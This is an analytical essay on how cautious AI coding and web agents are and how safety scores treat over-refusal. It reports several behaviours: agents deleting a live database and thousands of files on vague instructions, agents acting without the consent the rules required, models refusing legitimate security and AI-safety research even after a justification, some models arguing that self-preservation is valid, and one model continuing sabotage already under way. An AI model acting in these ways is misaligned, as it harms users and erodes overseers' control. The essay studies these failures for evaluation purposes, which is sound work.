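*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that lacked information they needed. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old file or undoing a release. Each task has 32 versions of the instruction, which differ in how clearly they describe the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The agents worked in isolated test environments with confirmation prompts switched off, and a program checked what they had changed.

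Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and agent software. The agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, by changing the wrong object or doing more than the task required. Across all runs, including those in which they did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

The agents did worst when the target was vague. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of their actions were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when it used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old one". Yet they acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with 70.9% when the target was exact. They acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared or live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%).

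How often an agent asked a question depended on the model and the software around it. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38% to 45% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 in under 2%. A small OpenAI coding model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex software but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, an open alternative. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated way to do it.

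They tested mostly small, cheap models, and real companies usually have more safeguards. But larger models made similar mistakes in the replicas of real incidents described earlier, and some of these mistakes have done serious damage. In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor was reportedly working on a test system for PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses. According to Ji and colleagues, nothing in the instruction confined the agent to the test system, and it deleted the live database and its backups. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that deleting the database took nine seconds.

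The agent could have prevented that loss by asking which system to change. Other accidents are harder to prevent this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another one. An agent that overlooks a junction may treat the deletion as harmless and not ask. It needs to inspect the folder more carefully before deleting anything.

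### Why do the two benchmarks disagree?

SteerBench-Work gives the model enough evidence to determine whether an action is safe, while many UnderSpecBench instructions leave that evidence out. A good agent would therefore proceed more often on SteerBench-Work and ask more often on UnderSpecBench, but current models seem to do too little of each.

One possible reason is that agents judge an action by how dangerous it looks. A model that stops only when an action looks dangerous enough would hold a debt notice even after three signed checks, but would delete a branch when told to "remove the old branch", a routine-looking request, even if several branches fit the description. This can't be the full explanation, because the agents in UnderSpecBench should then have hesitated more when a live system was at risk, and they didn't.

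The tests also differ in whether they prompt the model to consider safety. SteerBench-Work asks the model directly whether an action should go ahead, while in UnderSpecBench the agent has to stop itself in the middle of a job without being prompted.

An older benchmark, *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2024), suggests that this second difference matters too. It gave three web agents 375 tasks in business software. At every step, the agents could see the relevant rules, including rules to get the user's consent before an irreversible action such as deleting a customer's record, but they often failed to ask. On average, they completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. Most violations involved acting without consent or improvising, for example by inventing data. The agent that got furthest with its tasks broke the consent rules 37 times, while another broke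 them only four times.

All three agents used GPT-4o, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. But missing information can't explain why the agents failed to ask, since they had been given the rules. An agent may be able to state that it should ask and still carry on without asking in the middle of a task, much as some agents refuse a request in text but make the tool call anyway.

Two model families appear in both of the 2026 benchmarks, although Ji and colleagues do not specify which version of DeepSeek V4 they used:

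| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised work wrongly held (SteerBench-Work) | 29% | 11–25% |
| Unsafe work wrongly allowed (SteerBench-Work) | 0% | 0–2% |
| Acted on the vaguest targets (UnderSpecBench) | 36–39% | 81% |
| Crossed a boundary, all runs (UnderSpecBench) | 27–28% | 46% |

Haiku was the more cautious of the two models on both tests, as we would expect if models differed in a general level of caution. But two models are far too few to establish this, and FlipAct found that reluctance to act mostly did not carry over between tests. Even if such a level exists, adjusting it would reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. A less cautious Haiku would release more authorised work but would probably also guess at more targets. Reducing both errors requires better sensitivity, as it does with refusals in chat.

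To find out what is going wrong, researchers could test the same models on the same actions, varying whether the missing evidence is supplied and whether the model is asked outright or left to stop itself. The two benchmarks differ in both respects and in their tasks.

### What does excess caution cost?

A needless hold may take only a few minutes of a reviewer's time, but the harm is much greater if the agent can't do its job at all. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave 97 harmless tasks that required tools to small Llama and Mistral models trained to resist prompt injection. Models trained with a method called SecAlign refused at the first step in 46% to 47% of tasks, before they had read any outside material that could contain an attack. The original models almost never did this.

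The agent software treated each refusal as an error and tried again, and the model often kept refusing until it ran out of steps. After training, Llama's completion rate fell from 86.6% to 63.9%, and Mistral's from 50.5% to 1.0%. The paper's abstract compares timeouts on 99% of tasks with 13% for undefended models, but the 99% is for the trained Mistral and the 13% is for the original Llama. The original Mistral timed out on 49.5% of tasks.

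This training did not improve protection against difficult attacks either. On a separate set of texts, the original Llama refused 82.7% of the attacks and none of the harmless texts. The SecAlign version refused 26.7% of the attacks and 24.6% of the harmless texts, so it barely distinguished between them.

Such losses can be avoided. Meta's version of SecAlign, applied to a newer Llama, completed 85.6% of the tasks and rarely refused harmless texts, although it caught somewhat fewer attacks than the model it came from. With another method, StruQ, most failures occurred because the models produced malformed commands, not because they were too cautious.

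Excess caution can also help attackers by slowing down the people who defend against them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect computer systems from professional hackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, if evasive and watered-down answers count as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and none of those about reading activity logs.

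Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. Saying that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, but only 13.7% of the same tasks when the researchers removed these statements. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, adds that models were somewhat more likely to help when a user described damage already under way, unless the request also contained alarming words or a claim of authorisation.

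A claim of authorisation warrants some doubt because an attacker can type the same words. Treating it as a warning sign might even be right if attackers make the claim more often than defenders do. But that reasoning doesn't apply to signed evidence from a trusted system, which is harder to fake. SteerBench-Work suggests that newer models sometimes discount signed evidence too.

Models have also refused to help with research meant to make AI safer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, placed four of them in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to do safety research. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

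The purpose of the research affected refusals most. The two models often declined work intended to make a model less autonomous, for instance, but whether they would be changing themselves or another model made little difference. Refusals also occurred in the institute's everyday work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format the text of the test scenarios because it objected to research on deception. In another project, Sonnet 4.5 agreed to help only after a researcher wrote a document explaining why the work was important, and the Opus preview still refused after reading it.

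Some of these refusals would support human control over AI, and others would weaken it. In some, the models argued that people should approve any change to an AI system's training. In others, they argued that a model's attempts to preserve itself were valid. A refusal rate counts both as caution, although only the first argument is a good reason to stop.

The later study *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues) found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview almost never refused such work, although they sometimes completed only part of it. Neither model started sabotaging research on its own. When the researchers gave them a task in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases and Opus 4.7 in none. The two models had nearly the same refusal rate, so refusals alone would not have revealed this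 difference.

### How do developers describe the right balance?

OpenAI (2025) publishes rules for its models in the Model Spec. The October 2025 version warns about misunderstandings, such as an assistant deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up their desktop. To avoid them, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. In a separate explanation, OpenAI adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects.

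When Anthropic introduced a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that a model needs to apply broad principles to use good judgement in unfamiliar situations. Rigid rules can produce bad results in unforeseen cases. Anthropic keeps some absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes behaviour because they are more predictable and easier to test.

Both companies therefore want an agent's caution to depend on the situation. Their principles don't specify how many needless questions are worth asking to prevent one disaster, and models don't yet follow the principles reliably. Under OpenAI's approach, an agent should guess less often when a wrong guess could do more damage. In UnderSpecBench, the small OpenAI model running in OpenCode acted in 60% of runs with contained risks and 55% of runs with wider ones. In Codex, it acted in 47% and 49%, respectively.

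Developers also influence how cautious an agent is through the software around the model. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission. Some of these approvals may be due to approval fatigue. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer modes in which an automated reviewer checks proposed actions, so that people face fewer requests. Such a reviewer makes much the same decision as the models in SteerBench-Work, and it could likewise block authorised work. It could also fail to notice that an action has the wrong target unless it can see the user's original request.

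## What is lost when safety scores penalise caution?

A company that wants its agents to delay authorised work less often needs a score that drops when they delay it too much. Many evaluators now adjust their safety scores, either by subtracting points for needless refusals or by averaging safety with helpfulness. Each adjustment determines how many needless refusals count as much as one harmful response, and few evaluators state the number they have chosen.

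### Six ways to score the same behaviour

The simplest score, the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response. It ignores harmless requests.

Safety minus over-refusal, which statisticians call Youden's J, is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of request, equals (J + 1)/2, so both scores rank models in the same order.

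The harmonic mean of two rates x and y is 2xy/(x + y), which stays close to the lower rate. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Kim et al., 2025) uses it to combine the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests with the rate at which it fulfills harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini refused 7.4% of the harmful requests and fulfilled 91.8% of the harmless ones, so its harmonic mean is 13.7%, compared with an ordinary average of 49.6%.

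Completion under policy, which Levy and colleagues introduced for web agents, is the share of tasks that an agent finishes without breaking any rule.

A residual score is what remains of a safety score after an analyst subtracts the part predicted by over-refusal, the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. For example, we can fit a straight line to the refusal rates of 17 models in *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026). The line predicts that a model's refusal rate on harmful requests will be 71% plus 0.57 percentage points for each percentage point of harmless requests it refuses. The residual is the model's actual refusal rate on harmful requests minus this prediction.

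The table applies all six scores to models A and B from the earlier example, and to two models whose behaviour does not depend on the request. A refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and B refuses 98% and 30%. For completion under policy, we assume that half the tasks would break a rule and that the models succeed at any permitted task they attempt.

| Score | Refuses everything | Does everything | Model A | Model B |
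|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (lower is better) | 0% | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| Safety minus over-refusal | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Completion under policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Residual, in percentage points | −28 | −71 | +13 | +10 |

Model A beats B on every score except the attack success rate, but a careless model's result depends heavily on which score is used. The harmonic mean is zero for a model that refuses every request and for one that refuses none, yet a model that refused half of all requests at random would score 0.50. That is higher than 16 of the 18 models that In and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones (31.9% against 20.0%).

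The model that does everything beats A on completion under policy, which counts the tasks an agent finishes without breaking a rule. Half the tasks earn nothing whether the agent refuses them or breaks a rule, so refusing gains nothing on those tasks and loses points on the rest. The score works better when every task has a permitted way to finish, such as asking the user before deleting a record. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) reports completion under policy alongside the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the rules. An agent that did nothing would score 100% on the second measure.

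With residual scores, each extra point of over-refusal lowers a model's score by 0.57 points in this sample, but the penalty would be different with a different set of models.

### What does a harmful response cost?

Suppose that 5% of requests are harmful and that a miss costs as much as k needless refusals. In 100 requests, A misses an average of 0.5 harmful ones and needlessly refuses 9.5 harmless ones, while B misses 0.1 and needlessly refuses 28.5:

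cost of A = 0.5k + 9.5

cost of B = 0.1k + 28.5

B is therefore the better model once k exceeds 47.5. Refusing everything costs 95, and doing everything costs 5k, so the best of the four policies depends on k:

| Cost of a miss, in needless refusals | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below 2.1 | Do everything |
| 2.1 to 47.5 | Model A |
| 47.5 to 665 | Model B |
| Above 665 | Refuse everything |

Balanced accuracy gives the harmful requests as a group the same weight as the harmless ones. When 5% of requests are harmful, each miss counts as much as 19 needless refusals. Anyone who uses balanced accuracy to choose a model for such a workload implicitly accepts that ratio. It may be about right when a miss produces an offensive joke, but it is far too low when a miss wipes a company's database. The ratio also depends only on how rare harmful requests are. If they made up 1% of the workload, each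 miss would count as much as 99 needless refusals, even if the harm were the same.

### When counting over-refusal changes the verdict

Evaluators still have a good reason to count over-refusal, because a model can otherwise win by refusing everything. Averaging several benchmarks doesn't prevent this. Five of the six refusal benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed reward refusing, so on a plain average of the six, a model that refused everything would score 83%, and B would beat A by 93% to 90%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend that evaluators justify the weights in any combined score.

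Xing Li and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models and concluded that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, are generally safer. But they judged safety by the attack success rate. A later study, *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?*, shows how much the choice of safety score can matter. It compared five reasoning models with related models that answer directly, giving each model 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 100 harmless ones from OR-Bench in each of three runs.

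| Reasoning model | Refused, harmful / harmless | Related model | Refused, harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 96% / 49% | GPT-4.1 Mini | 90% / 7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 89% / 46% | Qwen3 235B Instruct | 95% / 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% / 39% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97% / 32% |
| QwQ 32B | 78% / 4% | Qwen 2.5 72B | 75% / 3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% / 14% | DeepSeek V3 | 78% / 24% |

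o4-mini ranked third of 17 models and GPT-4.1 Mini seventh when the score counted only refusals of harmful prompts. When over-refusal was subtracted, GPT-4.1 Mini came first and o4-mini sixteenth. The paper says the same reversal occurs with Qwen3 and Gemini, but in those pairs the reasoning model did worse on both kinds of prompt, so it loses under any scoring that counts both. DeepSeek R1 did better than its counterpart on both. OpenAI's pair is the only one where the result clearly depends on the metric.

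If half of all requests were harmful, o4-mini would be the better choice once a miss was more than seven times as bad as a needless refusal. If 5% were harmful, a miss would have to be more than 133 times as bad. Weighting misses nine times as heavily put o4-mini slightly ahead, but with that weighting a model that refused everything would score 0.80 and beat 12 of the 17 real models.

Signal detection theory gives a fairer comparison. GPT-4.1 Mini has a d' of about 2.8 and o4-mini about 1.8, so GPT-4.1 Mini was better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. If its developer lowered its refusal threshold until it refused 96% of harmful prompts, as o4-mini does, it should refuse only about 16% of harmless ones. Safety minus over-refusal alone wouldn't show that GPT-4.1 Mini distinguished the prompts better, because that score also changes when only the threshold moves, as between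 A and B.

The gap may also matter less for ordinary users. In a small check, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini both correctly handled all 25 harmful prompts and all 25 harmless queries from real conversations that had set off a moderation filter.

### Caution that counts as an error

Every adjusted score depends on someone deciding which refusals were needless, and evaluators disagree about what a refusal is. SteerBench-Work counts a question as a hold, while *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) instructs its judge to count a normal clarifying question as a non-refusal.

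Suppose B's caution includes asking questions. Of 100 harmful requests, it refuses 90, responds to 8 with a question and carries out 2. Of 100 harmless ones, it refuses 5, responds to 25 with a question and carries out 70. B's balanced accuracy is 0.84 if questions count as refusals and 0.925 if they count as non-refusals. A scores 0.90, so whether B ranks above or below A depends only on how questions are counted.

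The default scoring in *MemRiskBench* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, counts every refusal as a failure, even in two kinds of scenario where refusing is the safe response. *MemRiskBench* also provides a version that gives credit for those refusals. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) has its judge separate over-refusals from refusals justified by a policy, an approval requirement or a hazard.

Partial help is harder to classify. In the biology benchmark *RefusalBench*, DeepSeek R1 never fully refused requests in the middle tier of risk, but it sometimes gave only part of what the user wanted, which a count of refusals would miss. However, among the models that often gave partial answers, only 32% of those answers cited a safety concern, so the rest may not reflect caution.

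The label "harmless" can also be wrong or open to dispute. One prompt labelled harmless in the chain-of-thought study asks for other ways to enter a restricted building, "keeping in mind safety". DeepSeek R1 got credit for answering, and Qwen3 lost credit for refusing. If a sensible expert would decline 10% of the prompts in a "harmless" set, a model with perfect judgement would have a 10% over-refusal rate, the same as A's.

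In and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem that pairs each request with a user profile. A question about how to start a fire quickly counts as harmful if the user is a convicted arsonist, but not if the user has no criminal record. Most tests give no such information, so their labels assume something about who is asking. People can still disagree about the right response when a profile is given. The benchmark expects a model to refuse when a user with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita, though many people would think that choice should be left to the user.

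Most scores also give no weight to whether a mistake is reversible. Under Levy and colleagues' rules, an agent can ask for the required consent and still finish the task, because the simulated user always approves. But any violation reduces the credit for a task to zero, so an agent that opens a forbidden page loses as much as one that permanently deletes a customer's record. Someone who tunes an agent on this score has no reason to make it more careful about deleting the record than about opening the page.

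### What happens when the score becomes a training target?

If a developer trains B to maximise balanced accuracy, the easiest way to raise the score may be to move the threshold. With B's ability to recognise danger unchanged, the best threshold is c = 0, at which B would refuse 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy would rise from 0.84 to 0.90, but it would carry out five times as many harmful requests. In effect, this would turn B into A. If 5% of requests are harmful, the change is an improvement only if a miss does less than 47.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal.

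A model can also learn to avoid the wording of a refusal without becoming more useful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of training against false refusals, calls this "pseudo-compliance" and finds it common enough to require a stricter judge. But training can also make answers more useful. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated each answer to check whether fewer refusals meant more useful help. Needless refusals fell from 21.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.0% with a new training method, while useful answers rose from 66.5% to 76.0%. Most of the refusals the new method removed therefore seem to have become useful answers.

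For agents, the equivalent risk is that a model learns to guess. If a test penalises every question about an authorised task, a model can score higher by picking one of two folders called "Accounts" than by asking which one the user meant.

### Scoring the answer instead of the refusal

Developers can also stop rewarding refusals as such. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a method OpenAI used to train GPT-5. Refusal training had taught earlier models to decide whether to answer by judging the request. In one example, OpenAI's o3 gave full electrical details for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

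Safe-completion training judges the answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product. A severe violation of OpenAI's rules scores 0 for safety, and a minor one scores between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing the task, or by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. A flat refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous details might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, which earns 0.6.

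Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two models that differed only in their safety training and giving them about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous prompts, about as safe on the others, and more helpful on all of them. Its largest gain in helpfulness, over one point on a four-point scale, was on malicious prompts. But a flat refusal scores 1 on that scale and a response that adds safety advice scores 2, so much of the gain may come from better-explained refusals.

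In a separate test, human reviewers judged safety for themselves instead of using OpenAI's rules. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The method also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 biology prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but the matched models showed a similar shift.

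The reward still trades off harm against helpfulness. Its lowest value is zero, so a disastrous answer scores no lower than a useless one. If a full answer is worth 1 and a cautious one 0.6, the model maximises its average reward by answering in full whenever the chance of a severe violation is below 40%. If a severe violation earned −100 instead of 0, that threshold would be about 0.4%.

Later results show that partial answers are often unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks. The models almost never refused the ambiguous versions. Answers that stayed on topic but kept to generalities were unsafe 58% of the time, slightly more often than direct answers (52%). When the models turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with it, only 19% of their answers were unsafe.

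GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness, but its answers were sometimes less cautious than its own assessments of the prompts. When Uppaal and colleagues showed it ambiguous prompts that it had answered unsafely, it often classified them as needing a limited answer or a refusal. An AI judge scored all the answers, and its harm ratings for ambiguous prompts differed from human ratings by an average of 0.78 on a 0–3 scale, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

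A model can also become more useful without refusing less. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal states so that it refuses the same requests as before but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

Some tasks, such as sending a payment, can't be done in part. But an agent can often find a safer way to finish the job, for example by archiving files instead of deleting them. *SABER* (2026), a test of coding agents, gives no safety credit for a blanket refusal when there is a clear, safe way to do the task. The comparison between models is much the same without this rule.

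### How should evaluators report caution?

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing the parts of a score separately. They should report sensitivity and the threshold, state how much weight they give each error, and count deferrals separately from refusals. The table does this for A and for the version of B that asks questions. As before, 5% of requests are harmful and a miss counts as much as k needless refusals. A question counts as much as q needless refusals, and we assume that users always answer correctly.

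| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: refused / asked about / carried out | 90% / 0% / 10% | 90% / 8% / 2% |
| Harmless requests: refused / asked about / carried out | 10% / 0% / 90% | 5% / 25% / 70% |
| d' and c, with questions as refusals | 2.56 and 0 | 2.58 and −0.76 |
| d' and c, with questions as non-refusals | 2.56 and 0 | 2.93 and +0.18 |
| Cost per 100 requests | 9.5 + 0.5k | 4.75 + 24.15q + 0.1k |

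If a question is less than about a fifth as bad as a needless refusal, B is better than A however bad a miss is. A question may be that minor when a user can reply in a few seconds, but not when an agent works overnight and each question holds it up until morning. Two companies could reasonably choose different models from the same table, which they couldn't do from a single score.

For agents, one value of k is rarely enough. A test could set k low for actions the user can undo and much higher for actions nobody can undo, and report the misses in each group separately. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest that developers could then write system prompts that set the refusal threshold to match these values.
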